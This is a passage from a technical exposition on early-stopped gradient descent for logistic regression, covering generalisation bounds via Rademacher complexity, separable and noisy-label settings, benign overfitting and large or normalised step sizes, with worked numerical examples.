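In simulations with 40,000 examples, accuracy on new inputs rose long after training accuracy when d/n was just below 1/2. Beck and colleagues find that a long delay also requires large σ. Strong noise makes w grow quickly towards a limit with a large norm, and accuracy on new inputs stays poor until b catches up. Stopping during this phase would give a worse predictor than continuing to train. The eventual 100% accuracy depends on a clean gap between the classes. When Beck and colleagues added enough noise along the separating axis, accuracy levelled off below 100%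 and the loss on new inputs eventually grew.

The logarithmic formula for the limiting norm comes from the two-point model. Simulations of the full model behave similarly, but Beck and colleagues do not prove how fast the norm diverges on random data or when gradient descent leaves the separable path.

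## From stopping time to a generalisation guarantee

The stopping time limits the norm of the weight vector, which in turn bounds how far the training loss can fall below the expected loss on new examples. Combining this bound with the comparator inequality gives a guarantee about new data. L(w) is still the training loss, and R(w) is the expected logistic loss on a new example from the same distribution.

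### Fitting random signs

The Rademacher complexity of the linear predictors with weight norm at most B measures how well their scores can agree with random labels. To define it, we replace the n training labels with fair coin flips σ₁, …, σₙ, each +1 or −1, and choose the weight vector w of norm at most B that maximises the average of σᵢ(w·xᵢ) over the training set. The complexity is this maximum, averaged over the coin flips.

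For a linear predictor w, the average of σᵢ(w·xᵢ) is the inner product of w with the vector (1/n)Σσᵢxᵢ, so the best w of norm B points along that vector and achieves B times its length. The squared length of Σσᵢxᵢ is the sum of n terms ‖xᵢ‖², each at most 1, and cross terms that average to zero because the coin flips are independent. The average squared length is therefore at most n, so the average length is at most √n and the complexity is at most B/√n. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook, gives the same bound. The bound does not depend on the number of features. For B = 10 and a million examples, the complexity is at most 0.01.

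To connect this with new data, imagine a second sample of n fresh examples. Its average loss stands in for R(w). Swapping the i-th examples of the two samples whenever σᵢ = −1 changes nothing about their joint distribution, and it turns the difference between the two average losses into two sums with random signs, one from each sample. The worst gap over the whole family is therefore, on average, at most twice the complexity of the losses. The logistic loss never changes by more than the score does, so the losses are no more complex than the scores. Hence the largest value of R(w) − L(w) over all w of norm at most B is, on average over training sets, at most

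2B/√n.

*Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues, 2025) formalises the general argument and the bound for norm-limited linear predictors in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

### Optimisation error and statistical error

Let u be a fixed comparator of norm at most B. Suppose that gradient descent stops at a planned time ηt, or earlier if its training loss falls to that of u. The comparator inequality bounds L(w_t) by L(u) + B²/(2ηt). Until the loss falls below that of u, the norm of w_t is at most 2B, so the complexity bound applies with 2B in place of B. Because u does not depend on the training data, the average of L(u) over training sets is R(u). Together these give, on average,

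R(w_t) ≤ R(u) + B²/(2ηt) + 4B/√n.

The second term on the right is the optimisation error, which shrinks with more steps, and the third is the statistical error, which shrinks only with more data. If the run stops early because it has reached the loss of u, the optimisation error disappears, and the predictor's norm is at most 2B plus the length of one gradient step.

With n = 1,000,000 and B = 10, the two errors are equal, at 0.04 each, when ηt = B√n/8 = 1,250. The expected loss is then at most 0.08 above that of the best predictor with norm 10 or less. More steps can at most halve this excess. A larger B allows comparison with predictors that have a lower expected loss, but it raises both error terms. With fewer than about 3,300 examples, the statistical term for B = 10 exceeds ln 2, the loss of the zero vector, so the guarantee is vacuous.

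A run that continues past the loss of u can have a norm above 2B. The bound ‖w_t‖ ≤ 1.18√(ηt), which holds for any data, still applies, and it gives

R(w_t) ≤ R(u) + B²/(2ηt) + 2.35√(ηt/n)

at every time chosen in advance. Here the last term rises with training, so the bound has a genuine minimum. In the example it is 0.123, at ηt of about 1,220. This is not much worse than 0.08, but the best value of this bound falls only like n^(−1/3), instead of n^(−1/2).

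The argument assumes independent examples from one distribution, inputs of norm at most 1, and gradient descent that starts at zero with a step size of at most 4. The labels need not follow the logistic model, and the data need not be separable. If the inputs have norm up to X instead, the statistical term is multiplied by X.

A ridge penalty does slightly better in this calculation. If the ridge solution's training loss is no lower than that of u, its norm cannot exceed ‖u‖, since otherwise u would have the lower penalised loss. The statistical term for ridge is then 2B/√n, half the term for early stopping. This difference is in the guarantees, and neither method was consistently better in the simulations by Paik and colleagues.

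**A version for a single training set.** The bounds so far are averages over training sets. We can also bound the excess for a single training set with high probability, because no one example has much influence on the worst gap. If every loss lies between −b and b, Sonoda and colleagues show that changing one example moves the gap by at most 2b/n, which adds b√(2 ln(1/δ)/n) to the bound for a failure probability of δ. For the logistic loss and predictors of norm at most 2B, the possible losses on an example span an interval of length only 2B, so the added term is 2B√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). In the example with δ = 1%, this is 0.030. The training loss of u can also differ from its expected loss by chance, which adds 0.015 with the same δ. With probability at least 98%, the excess is then at most about 0.126 instead of 0.08.

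### Fresh labels for the same inputs

The calculation is simpler if the inputs stay fixed and only the labels are random. Paik and colleagues measure the expected loss on fresh labels for the training inputs, which leaves out any error due to new inputs.

On an example with score s, the logistic loss is ln(1 + e^s) − s if the label is +1 and ln(1 + e^s) if it is −1, so the label affects only a term that is linear in s. Let pᵢ be the probability that the i-th label is +1, and let εᵢ be 1 − pᵢ if that label is +1 and −pᵢ if it is −1. For every w, the expected loss minus the training loss is then exactly g·w, where g is the average of the vectors εᵢxᵢ, so there is no need to take a worst case over a family of predictors.

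Adding g·(w_t − u) to both sides of the comparator inequality gives

R(w_t) − R(u) ≤ g·(w_t − u) − ‖w_t − u‖²/(2ηt) + ‖u‖²/(2ηt).

Whatever w_t is, the first two terms on the right sum to at most ηt‖g‖²/2. The distance term is what keeps the noise in check here. The variance of each εᵢ is at most 1/4, so for inputs of norm at most 1 the average of ‖g‖² is at most 1/(4n). On average,

R(w_t) ≤ R(u) + B²/(2ηt) + ηt/(8n).

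This bound holds at every stopping time, with no condition on the training loss. Its noise term grows in proportion to ηt. The bound is lowest at ηt = 2B√n, where it equals B/(2√n). The table compares the bound with the earlier guarantee for B = 10.

| Examples n | Best time ηt, new inputs | Excess loss at most | Best time ηt, same inputs | Excess loss at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 125 | 0.8 | 2,000 | 0.05 |
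| 1,000,000 | 1,250 | 0.08 | 20,000 | 0.005 |
| 100,000,000 | 12,500 | 0.008 | 200,000 | 0.0005 |

The two recommended stopping times differ by a factor of 16, although they may apply to the same run. Each balances the terms of an upper bound, and the time that minimises the true expected loss may be far from both. The bounds are more reliable for how the stopping time should scale, and both give ηt proportional to B√n.

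Paik and colleagues prove a high-probability version for general inputs, without requiring the true probabilities to follow the logistic formula. If the d features each have a typical size of 1, the inputs have norm about √d, and the excess over the best predictor of norm at most b is of order b√(d/n), up to logarithmic factors. Their bound for ridge is twice as large because of how they prove it. The ridge solution also satisfies the comparator inequality, as an earlier section showed, so the smaller bound holds for ridge with λ = 1/(ηt) too.

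### True weights with infinite norm

The guarantees above compare w_t with the best predictor of a limited norm. Wu and colleagues compare it with the best predictor of any norm. They assume that the labels follow the logistic model with a true weight vector w*, and that the inputs are normally distributed with mean zero. There can be infinitely many features, which after a rotation are uncorrelated and have variances ν₁ ≥ ν₂ ≥ … whose sum V is finite.

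The true score w*·x must have a finite variance, Σᵢ νᵢ(w*ᵢ)², but the norm of w* can still be infinite. With νᵢ = 1/i² and every true weight equal to 1, the variance is about 1.64, while the sum of the squared weights diverges. No finite B then bounds ‖w*‖, so a guarantee that depends on ‖w*‖ would be useless.

Their first theorem replaces w* with a shortened comparator. Keep the k true weights that contribute most to the variance of the score, set the rest to zero, and call the result w*_k. Stop as soon as the training loss is no higher than that of w*_k. With probability at least 1 − δ, the excess expected loss is then at most a constant times

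√(max{1, V‖w*_k‖²} · ln²(n/δ)/n) + (variance of the discarded part of the score).

The first term is the statistical error for predictors with norm at most about 2‖w*_k‖, where √V acts as the typical length of the inputs. The second is the increase in expected loss from discarding weights. It is at most half those weights' contribution to the score's variance, because the expected loss has bounded curvature. There is no optimisation term because gradient descent runs until its training loss matches the comparator's.

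In the example with unit weights and n = 1,000,000, keeping 100 weights gives a comparator of norm 10. The discarded variance is about 0.01, and the first term is 0.013 before the logarithm. With δ = 1%, the logarithm multiplies the first term by 18, to about 0.24, and the theorem leaves the constant unspecified. The theorem therefore describes how the excess falls with n far better than how large the excess is at a given n.

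If k grows slowly enough with n, both terms tend to zero. Wu and colleagues require only that ‖w*_k‖ grow more slowly than n, but it must grow more slowly than √n/ln n for their bound to tend to zero. Such a k always exists, so for every problem of this kind, the stopping time can be chosen so that the excess loss tends to zero as n grows. The predicted probabilities then also approach the true ones, because their mean squared error is at most half the excess logistic loss.

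The guarantee is much weaker for classification errors. An excess logistic loss of 0.08 allows a root-mean-square error of up to 0.2 in the probabilities and, by the square-root rule from the first section, an excess zero-one error of up to 0.4. Reducing the bound on zero-one error to 0.1 requires an excess logistic loss of 0.005, which takes 256 times as many examples when the excess falls like 1/√n.

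**A finite norm.** If ‖w*‖ is finite, the run can continue until its training loss matches that of w* itself. This is usually later, since the shortened comparator tends to have a higher training loss. For this rule, the second theorem bounds the excess loss by a constant times

‖w*‖ · (k/n + √((ν_{k+1} + ν_{k+2} + …)/n) + √V · ln(n‖w*‖V/δ)/n),

assuming that ‖w*‖ and V are not small and ν₁ is not large. Here k is a free number that appears only in the analysis, and the best choice counts. The first k directions each cost 1/n, as in a classical model with k parameters. For all the remaining directions together, the limit on the norm keeps the cost at the square root of their total variance over n.

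The faster rate comes from a local version of Rademacher complexity. The expected loss curves upwards around w*, so a predictor with small excess loss must give scores close to those of w*. Once a crude bound has ruled out the predictors with large excess loss, the analysis only has to cover a small neighbourhood of w*, which has a much lower complexity than the whole ball.

The table gives the rates, without logarithmic factors, when νᵢ = i^(−a) and the i-th weight contributes i^(−b) to the variance of the score. The norm of w* is finite when b > a + 1.

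| a | b | Norm of w* | Excess loss, first rule | Excess loss, second rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | finite | n^(−1/2) | n^(−2/3) |
| 4 | 6 | finite | n^(−1/2) | n^(−4/5) |
| 2 | 2 | infinite | n^(−1/3) | no guarantee |
| 2 | 1.5 | infinite | n^(−1/5) | no guarantee |

Cutting the excess loss to a tenth requires about 18 times as many examples at the n^(−4/5) rate and 100,000 times as many at the n^(−1/5) rate. In a problem with d features of variance 1 and a true norm of about 1, the first theorem gives a rate of √(d/n) and the second a rate of d/n. Up to logarithms, d/n is the best possible rate for maximum likelihood with a fixed number of features. It improves on the square-root rate of Paik and colleagues, but only under the logistic model, which they do not assume.

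Both stopping rules depend on w*, so nobody can apply them to real data. The theorems describe what an optimally tuned stopping time could achieve. *Minimax Optimal Early-Stopped Gradient Descent for Gaussian Mixture Classification* (Buna, Liu and Rebeschini, 2026) uses another oracle rule, which stops when ‖w_t‖ first reaches 4‖w*‖. Wu and colleagues also caution that their two bounds do not show the true trade-off between stopping too early and too late.

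The first theorem still holds if the labels do not follow the logistic model. In that case w* is the minimiser of the expected logistic loss, and the inputs need only have tails as light as those of a normal distribution, but the conclusions about probabilities and classification errors no longer follow.

**Boosting and shallow networks.** According to Wu and colleagues, Zhang and Yu had already proved in 2005 that early-stopped boosting is consistent, meaning that its classification error approaches the lowest attainable one as the amount of data grows. Boosting builds a weighted vote of many simple classifiers and can be read as descent that changes one weight at a time. The sum of the absolute weights, which takes the place of the Euclidean norm, therefore never exceeds the sum of the step sizes. Ji, Li and Telgarsky used related ideas in 2021 to prove that early-stopped shallow networks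 are consistent. Their analysis applies to the "lazy" regime, in which the weights stay so close to their starting values that the network behaves almost like a linear predictor with fixed features.

### Populations that are themselves separable

In the logistic model, labels are noisy, and a training set that happens to be separable is so because there are many features. If instead the whole population is separable, meaning that some direction gives every possible example a margin of at least γ, then the norm of w_t grows only logarithmically, and long training hardly increases the expected loss.

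The plain complexity bound already suggests this. With inputs of norm at most 1, the comparator in the max-margin direction gave ‖w_t‖ ≤ (2 ln(γ²ηt) + √2)/γ. For γ = 0.1, this is about 198 at ηt = 10⁶ and 475 at ηt = 10¹². With a million examples, the corresponding bounds on the gap are 0.40 and 0.95. Training a million times longer multiplies the bound by only 2.4, although both values are too large to be useful.

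Shamir obtains much better values by counting classification errors. The argument uses the exponential loss and gradient flow. If the training loss is ε, at most a fraction p of the examples can have a loss above ε/p, so the rest have m ≥ ln(p/ε). Dividing m by the norm, which is at most 2 ln(1/ε)/γ, gives their margin in the current direction. Since ε is at most 1/(γ²t) after time t, setting p = ε^α shows that at least a fraction 1 − (γ²t)^(−α) of the training examples have a margin above (1 − α)γ/2, for any α between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.1, t = 1,000,000 and α = 1/2, at least 99% of them have a margin above γ/4.

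A standard result about large margins turns this into a bound on the error on new examples. Up to logarithmic factors, Shamir gets

1/(γ²t) + 1/(γ²n),

with high probability at every time t. The theorem also covers gradient descent on the logistic loss with step size 1. The error bound falls with training until t is about n and then stays at a level that no learning algorithm can improve much in this setting. For γ = 0.1 and a million examples, that level is about 0.0001 before logarithms and constants.

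The term 1/(γ²t) is close to the best possible. In Shamir's example, a large majority of training points have yx = (1, 0) and a small minority have yx = (−1/2, 3γ). Gradient descent first fits the majority, which pushes the scores of the minority in the wrong direction, and then corrects them slowly. In the worst case, at least n/(26γ²t) training points, rounded down, are still misclassified after t steps. With γ = 0.1, a million points and 10,000 steps, this is at least 384 points. Classifying every point correctly can take on the order of n/γ² steps.

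A predictor with a low classification error can still have a high logistic loss. *Stochastic linear optimization never overfits with quadratically-bounded losses on general data* (Telgarsky, 2022) bounds the expected loss for stochastic gradient descent that uses one fresh example at each step. The theorem assumes that some comparator u has an expected loss at most of order ‖u‖²/t, where t is the number of steps, and a bounded loss on every example. Then, for a constant step size and a fixed failure probability, the average expected loss of the first t iterates is, with high probability, at most of order ‖u‖²/t. If the population is separable with margin γ, u can have length ln(γ²t)/γ in the max-margin direction, which gives a rate of ln²(γ²t)/(γ²t).

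The comparator need not separate the population, so the theorem extends to approximately separable cases. Telgarsky also plots 100 runs of 400 steps on a distribution over four points in the plane, two of which together have 90% of the probability. The runs head towards vectors of low norm and low loss for a long time, and turn only slowly towards the max-margin direction. A low-norm comparator therefore describes this part of training better than the max-margin direction does.

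For gradient descent on a fixed training set, Schliserman and Koren (2022), in *Stability vs Implicit Bias of Gradient Methods on Separable Data and Beyond*, prove that the expected logistic loss after T steps is of order

ln²(T)/(γ²T) + ln²(T)/(γ²n).

Some generalisation guarantees use algorithmic stability, which measures how much the final predictor changes if we replace one training example. In most analyses this change grows at least in proportion to the number of steps. However, when an input has norm at most 1, the gradient of the logistic loss on that example is never larger than the loss, so an example that the predictor already fits well has little effect on the rest of the run. The result therefore becomes more stable as the training loss falls, and further fitting does not have to increase the generalisation gap.

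This bound eventually rises, unlike the classification error. For γ = 0.1 and a million examples, again ignoring constants, the second term is 0.019 after a million steps and 0.076 after 10¹². It reaches 1 only when ln T = 100, which takes more than 10⁴³ steps.

Schliserman and Koren (2023), in *Tight Risk Bounds for Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, reach the same rate by combining a low norm, a low training loss and Rademacher complexity, as at the start of this section. The plain complexity bound would give a statistical term proportional to ‖w_t‖/√n. They use a sharper 2010 result by Srebro and colleagues, which replaces this term with one of order ‖w_t‖²/n when the training loss is close to zero, and this gives the ln²(T)/(γ²n) rate. The numerical constant in their theorem may be as large as 100,000, so this bound too is informative only about rates.

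Schliserman and Koren also prove a matching lower bound. Their distribution includes an example with probability 1/n, which is missing from the training set with constant probability. Training on the other examples gives it a negative score whose magnitude grows with the norm of w. Their loss has a logistic-type tail for correct predictions but grows quadratically for wrong ones. The logistic loss grows only linearly for wrong predictions, and on the same distribution it would give a lower bound of order ln(T)/(γn). This leaves a gap between the upper and lower bounds for the logistic loss, and they leave open whether limiting the slope of the loss improves the rate.

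These results depend on the exponential tail of the logistic loss. For a loss that falls like 1/m, the bound for constant γ is of order T^(−1/3) + T^(2/3)/n. It is lowest at about T = n, where both terms equal n^(−1/3), or 0.01 for a million examples. After 100 times as many steps, the second term is 0.22. In the construction of Ji and colleagues, the limiting direction for this loss has a margin of only order n^(−1/2), which is too small for standard margin bounds to guarantee anything. For such losses, early stopping improves the guarantee even when every label is correct.

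## Stopping early and training to the limit on noisy data

Long training does little harm when the whole population is separable, but this changes when the labels are noisy. With more features than examples, the training set is separable even if the labels are partly random, so gradient descent eventually produces an interpolating predictor, one that classifies every training example correctly, including those with wrong labels.

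Wu and colleagues simulated such a problem with 1,000 examples and 2,000 independent, normally distributed features, where the i-th feature has variance 1/i². The labels follow the logistic model, with true weights of 1 for the first 100 features and 0 for the rest. The true weight vector w* has norm 10 and misclassifies about 29% of examples. Roughly 290 of the 1,000 training labels therefore differ from the best possible predictor's output, and an interpolating predictor has to reproduce all of them.

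At a suitable stopping time, both the expected logistic loss and the zero-one error on new data were close to their lowest attainable values. Both rose once gradient descent began to interpolate, because the growing norm makes the predicted probabilities too extreme and fitting the noise turns the weight vector away from the true direction. Rescaling the weights after training can undo only the growth of the norm.

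### What the growing norm costs

Wu and colleagues consider any sequence of weight vectors whose norm tends to infinity while the direction converges, as happens in gradient descent on separable data. They assume that the inputs are normally distributed, that the labels follow the logistic model, and that the limiting direction does not give every input a score of zero. The expected logistic loss then tends to infinity. The calibration error, which is the mean squared gap between the predicted and true probabilities, is at least e^(−Cs) in the limit, where s is the standard deviation of the true score w*·x and C is a constant.

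The proof uses inputs of ordinary length whose true score is at most 10s in absolute value and whose score under the limiting direction is at least some small κ in absolute value. Such inputs have positive probability. Once the direction of w is close to its limit, w gives each of them a score of at least κ‖w‖/2 in absolute value. Because their true score is bounded, each label still occurs with probability at least 1/(1 + e^(10s)). Whichever class the predictor chooses, the loss is at least κ‖w‖/2 when the other label occurs, so the expected loss grows at least in proportion to the norm. On the same inputs, the predicted probability tends to 0 or 1 while the true probability stays away from both, which gives the bound on the calibration error.

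In the simulated problem, s is about 1.28, and w*, which has the perfect direction, has an expected loss of 0.56. Multiplying w* by about 2.5 raises the loss to 0.69, the same as that of the zero vector, and multiplying it by 10 raises the loss to about 2.05. In the limit of infinite norm, the calibration error is about 0.10, which corresponds to a typical gap of 0.32 between the predicted and the true probability. No other direction has a lower calibration error in that limit, because a predictor that outputs only 0 or 1 is off by at least the probability of the less likely label.

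The theorem does not give a rate, but the expected loss diverges at most logarithmically in the number of steps t, because it exceeds ln 2 by at most a multiple of the norm, and the norm eventually grows like ln t. Temperature scaling on held-out data can undo this increase in the loss, but it cannot lower the zero-one error.

### What fitting the noise does to the direction

A second theorem of Wu and colleagues shows that, with high probability, every interpolating predictor has an excess zero-one error above a lower bound that shrinks only logarithmically with the number of examples n. The theorem again assumes normal inputs and the logistic model. After a rotation and a rescaling that make the features independent with variance 1, the true score must depend on only k of them. The standard deviation s must lie between two positive constants, n must be at least a constant times k ln k,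 and the number of features d must be of order n ln n.

The proof splits the weight vector into its parts on the k informative features and on the rest. Because the labels are noisy, any predictor of norm 1 that uses only the informative features gets many training examples clearly wrong. At least n/(8(1 + e^s)) of the n examples have an m of −0.4 or less, which is 3.4% of them when s = 1.

To interpolate, a predictor must use the uninformative features to correct these examples. A weight vector of norm 1 on those features can give N such examples an m of at most about √(2d/N), so the predictor's uninformative part must be at least of order √(n/d) times as long as its informative part. On new inputs, the uninformative part adds only noise to the score. In the rescaled features, it turns the weight vector away from the true direction by an angle θ of at least order √(n/d).

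When this angle θ is small, the excess error is about 0.1sθ², with θ in radians. The growth is quadratic because a small rotation changes the prediction only for inputs close to the true boundary, where the two labels are almost equally likely and a different prediction adds little error. The floor is therefore of order n/d, which is 1/ln n when d is of order n ln n.

Wu and colleagues state a higher floor, of order 1/√(ln n). The last step of their proof uses the inequality 1 − 1/√(1 + x) ≥ c√x for a positive constant c, which fails for small x because the left side is then only about x/2. With the correct inequality, their proof gives a floor of order 1/ln n.

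The lower bound cannot be raised above that order, because some interpolating predictors reach it. We can construct one by starting from the true direction and adding the smallest-norm combination of uninformative features that corrects the misclassified training examples. With s = 1, n = 1 million examples and d = n ln n, or about 13.8 million features, this correction rotates the predictor about 7 degrees away from the true direction. Its excess error is then about 0.15 percentage points, on top of an unavoidable error of about 32%.

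A floor this low does little harm at realistic sample sizes, but it shrinks very slowly. Halving an excess of order 1/ln n requires squaring the number of examples, for instance from a million to a trillion, so reaching an excess of ε takes a number of examples exponential in 1/ε. For early stopping, the guarantees in the previous section and the square-root rule give an excess of order n^(−1/4) when the norm of w* is finite. Halving that takes 16 times as many examples, so the number needed is polynomial in 1/ε. This comparison is across problems in which d grows with n, because with d fixed the training set would eventually stop being separable.

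Gradient descent cannot find the best interpolating predictor, because the construction above requires knowing w*. It converges to the max-margin direction, which may be much worse. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the excess error of the max-margin direction stays above a constant, especially when the feature variances decay fast.

### A mixture model with flipped labels

Buna and colleagues study a different source of noise, randomly flipped labels. The inputs of the two classes are normally distributed around centres μ and −μ, with the same covariance matrix Σ. Each label then flips with probability p < 1/2. The best classifier is linear, with weight vector w* = Σ⁻¹μ. If each centre lies s standard deviations from the boundary, this classifier's error is p + (1 − 2p)Φ(−s), where Φ(−s) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below −s.

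With flips, the labels no longer follow the logistic model. Far from the boundary, the logistic formula gives probabilities close to 0 or 1, but the flips keep the true probability between p and 1 − p. Buna and colleagues show that the weight vector with the lowest expected logistic loss still points in the direction of w* but is shorter than without flips. It equals ρw*, where ρ is 2 without flips and between 0 and 2 with them. With 10% flips and s = 1, ρ is about 1.1.

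**A stopping rule stated as a norm limit.** Gradient descent starts from zero and stops at the first step at which

‖w_t‖ ≥ 4‖w*‖.

When d is at least n, the training set is almost surely separable, so the rule stops the run. The factor 4 comes from the comparator inequality with u = ρw*, whose norm is at most 2‖w*‖. While w_t has a higher training loss than u, its norm is below 2‖u‖ ≤ 4‖w*‖. So once the norm reaches 4‖w*‖, the training loss is no higher than that of u. The last step adds at most 1 to the norm, so the final norm is at most 4‖w*‖ + 1.

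The rest of the analysis uses only the bounded norm and the low enough training loss. The vector with the lowest training loss among those of norm at most 4‖w*‖ also has both properties, so the same guarantee applies to training with an explicit norm limit. Like the oracle rules in the previous section, both versions require knowing w* or at least its norm.

**The rates.** Let νᵢ be the variances of the noise along its independent directions, in decreasing order. Up to constants and smaller terms, the excess zero-one error of the stopped predictor is at most

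(1/n) Σᵢ νᵢ/(νᵢ + h) + h

for any sufficiently small h. The sum is called the effective rank, and it roughly counts the directions with variance above h. Its terms are the fractions that ridge regression with penalty h fits in each direction. A smaller h reduces the second term but increases the effective rank, so the best h balances the two.

If νᵢ = i^(−2a) with a > 1/2, about h^(−1/(2a)) directions have variance above h. Setting this number equal to nh gives an excess of order n^(−2a/(2a+1)). If νᵢ = e^(−bi), about ln(1/h)/b directions have variance above h, and the same step gives an excess of order (ln n)/n.

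Buna and colleagues also prove that no method, linear or not, can guarantee a better rate over all centres μ with ‖w*‖ up to a fixed limit. Rates with this property are called minimax-optimal. The proof covers all variances that decay fast and smoothly enough, including both of these patterns.

A separate theorem shows that every interpolating predictor in this model has an excess error of at least order n/d when s is of constant order and d is at least a sufficiently large multiple of n. The proof follows that of Wu and colleagues but drops the requirement that w* depend on only k features. When the noise has variance 1 in every direction, its distribution is unchanged by rotation, so any w* can be rotated onto a few coordinates. When d is of order n ln n, the lower bound is of order 1/ln n. If d/n stays fixed, the bound does not shrink as n grows, so interpolation remains suboptimal however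 many examples there are.

The table shows the three rates with all constants set to 1, so only the change down each column is meaningful.

| Examples n | Early stopping, νᵢ = i^(−2) | Early stopping, νᵢ = e^(−bi) | Floor for interpolation, d of order n ln n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.007 | 0.14 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001 | 0.000014 | 0.07 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.000001 | 0.00000002 | 0.05 |

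**From logistic loss to classification error.** The square-root rule from the first section would weaken these rates, since an excess logistic loss of order n^(−2/3) would guarantee only an excess error of order n^(−1/3). With flipped labels, the general version of the rule is even weaker, because it compares the predictor with the best function, linear or not. That function is not linear here, so the bound would not tend to zero.

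Buna and colleagues replace the rule with one that compares linear predictors only with each other. When the excess logistic loss is small enough, the excess zero-one error is at most a constant times that loss, rather than its square root. This fits the geometry above, because both quantities grow with the square of the distance from the optimum.

The constant can be very large because it contains the reciprocal of the logistic loss's curvature at a score of at least 3(4‖w*‖ + 1), if the largest variance is 1. With ‖w*‖ = 1 and 10% flips, the constant is above a million. The theorem therefore shows how the error scales with n but gives little information about its size for a given data set.

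Buna and colleagues simulated two problems with 972 examples, 3,888 features and 10% flipped labels. The variances were proportional to i^(−2) in one problem and to e^(−0.12i) in the other. In both, the median excess error over repeated runs first fell during training, then rose as gradient descent approached interpolation. When they varied the number of examples, the excess error fell at close to the predicted rates, both under the norm-based rule and at the best step in hindsight.

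### When overfitting is benign

Other researchers have proved that interpolating predictors can generalise well despite noisy labels, which they call benign overfitting. Bartlett, Long, Lugosi and Tsigler showed in 2020 that the excess risk of the least-squares exact fit with the smallest norm can tend to zero even though it reproduces a constant amount of noise, but only if the features have suitable variances. Chatterji and Long, Wang and Thrampoulidis, and others later found conditions under which the max-margin direction has the same property in classification. Several of these papers study the same mixture with flipped labels as Buna and colleagues.

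One way to prove such results is to use the tools for least squares. These apply because, with very many features, every training example becomes a support vector and the max-margin predictor coincides with the least-squares fit of the labels that has the smallest norm.

A predictor can fit wrong labels with little loss of test accuracy, as the following calculation shows. Take 1,000 examples, 100,000 features whose noise has variance 1, 10% flipped labels and a centre of norm 6. Let w be the sum of the vectors yx over the training set, which points in the direction of the first step of gradient descent from zero.

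- **Training examples.** The score of each training example includes the squared length of that example's own input, about 100,000, with the sign of its label. The shared signal contributes 28,800, in favour of clean labels and against flipped ones. The remaining noise has a standard deviation of about 11,100. The total has the sign of the training label on practically every example, flipped or not.
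- **New inputs.** A new input gets no such bonus from its own length. Its score has a mean of 28,800 towards the correct class and the same noise, so the predicted class is wrong only about 0.5% of the time.

The predictor fits about 100 flipped labels. Its error on new examples, whose labels can also be flipped, is still only about 10.4%, and the best possible error is 10%. Fitting the flipped labels does little harm because each training example has its own nearly private direction among the 100,000 features, and those directions hardly affect the scores of new inputs. Early stopping could not have kept the predictor from fitting noise here, because gradient descent interpolates the training data after its first step.

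This example does not contradict the lower bounds, because it either falls outside their assumptions or makes them too small to matter. The floor assumes that s stays of constant order as n grows, but here the two centres are so far apart that s is 6. In the proof by Buna and colleagues, the floor contains a factor of s·e^(−s²/2), which is about 0.00000009 for s = 6. The floor is also of order n/d, so it tends to zero when the number of features d grows faster than n. With d of order n ln n it shrinks too slowly to match early stopping, but with d of order n² it would shrink like 1/n.

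In the example, all 100,000 directions also have the same variance, so the correction for a wrong label spreads thinly over many of them. The optimal rates for early stopping instead assume variances that decay quickly, with little total variance left in the small directions. In linear regression, such variances prevent benign overfitting. Buna and colleagues caution that this doesn't transfer directly to classification, and their floor holds for every interpolating predictor regardless of how the variances decay. Still, slower decay can help the max-margin predictor in particular, and Wu and colleagues' conjecture is about variances that decay fast.

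The results on benign overfitting also concern only the zero-one error. On separable training data, the expected logistic loss still diverges as training continues if some new labels are unpredictable. In the example, stopping early would hardly change the predicted classes, but it would keep the predicted probabilities from becoming far too confident.

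## Larger steps and other optimisers

The results so far mostly concern plain gradient descent with a small constant step size. The step size affects how fast the norm grows, and the update rule can affect which norm early stopping limits.

### Dividing each step by the gradient or the loss

On separable data, plain gradient descent slows down because the gradient shrinks. Normalised gradient descent divides each step by the length of the gradient, so every step has length exactly η. A close variant divides by the training loss instead. The table shows how many steps each method needs for the predictor to reach a norm of 10 when trained on the single example x = 1.

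| Method | η | Steps to norm 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant step size | 1 | about 22,000 |
| Constant step size | 4 | about 5,500 |
| Gradient divided by the logistic loss | 1 | 11 |
| Gradient divided by its length | 1 | 10 |
| Constant step size | 20 | 1 |

With normalised steps, the predictor's norm after t steps is at most ηt on any data. On separable data it grows linearly, because each step has a component of at least γη along the max-margin direction, so the norm is also at least γηt.

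Linear growth also makes the predictor turn faster towards the max-margin direction. On the separable five-point set, the angle to that direction roughly halves each time the first weight doubles. Starting from 1.35 degrees, plain gradient descent needed about 130,000 steps for the first halving and 2.3 billion for the second. When steps of size 0.1 are divided by the loss, the first weight grows by 0.05 per step late in training, so the same two halvings take about 200 and 400 steps. Nacson and colleagues proved in 2019 that normalised steps on the exponential loss close the margin gap at rate ln t/√t, and later work improved this to 1/t.

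The match with ridge still holds if we penalise ln L instead of L. For the exponential loss, dividing the gradient by L gives ordinary gradient descent on ln L, which is convex. With inputs of norm at most 1, the curvature of ln L never exceeds 1, so the comparator inequality holds for ln L whenever η is at most 1, and the matching penalty on ln L has strength 1/(ηt). On the single example, ln L is −w, and after ten steps of size 1 both gradient descent and the ridge solution are at exactly 10. With a penalty on L, the same strength λ = 1/(ηt) = 0.1 gives a norm of only 1.75, and reaching 10 requires a strength of e^(−10)/10, or about 0.0000045.

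Zhang and Cao (2026), in *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent*, construct a transformer in which each layer performs one normalised gradient descent step on the exponential loss of the examples in its input. The number of layers therefore sets the number of steps, as the stopping time does in a training loop.

### Large constant steps

On a single example, a large step only moves w further in the same direction. With several examples it can overshoot. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2024), in *Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Loss*, use a toy data set whose vectors yx are (1, 0.2) and (−2, 0.2), each occurring twice. The max-margin direction is (0, 1), with a margin of 0.2. In their runs the loss falls steadily with η = 4 but oscillates with η = 8, 16 and 32. With η = 32, gradient descent from zero gives these values:

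| Step | w | Training loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0.69 |
| 1 | (−8.0, 3.2) | 3.68 |
| 2 | (8.0, 6.4) | 7.35 |
| 3 | (−24.0, 9.6) | 11.04 |
| 4 | (−8.0, 12.8) | 2.73 |
| 14 | (3.6, 43.8) | 0.091 |
| 15 | (−1.8, 44.4) | 0.0004 |

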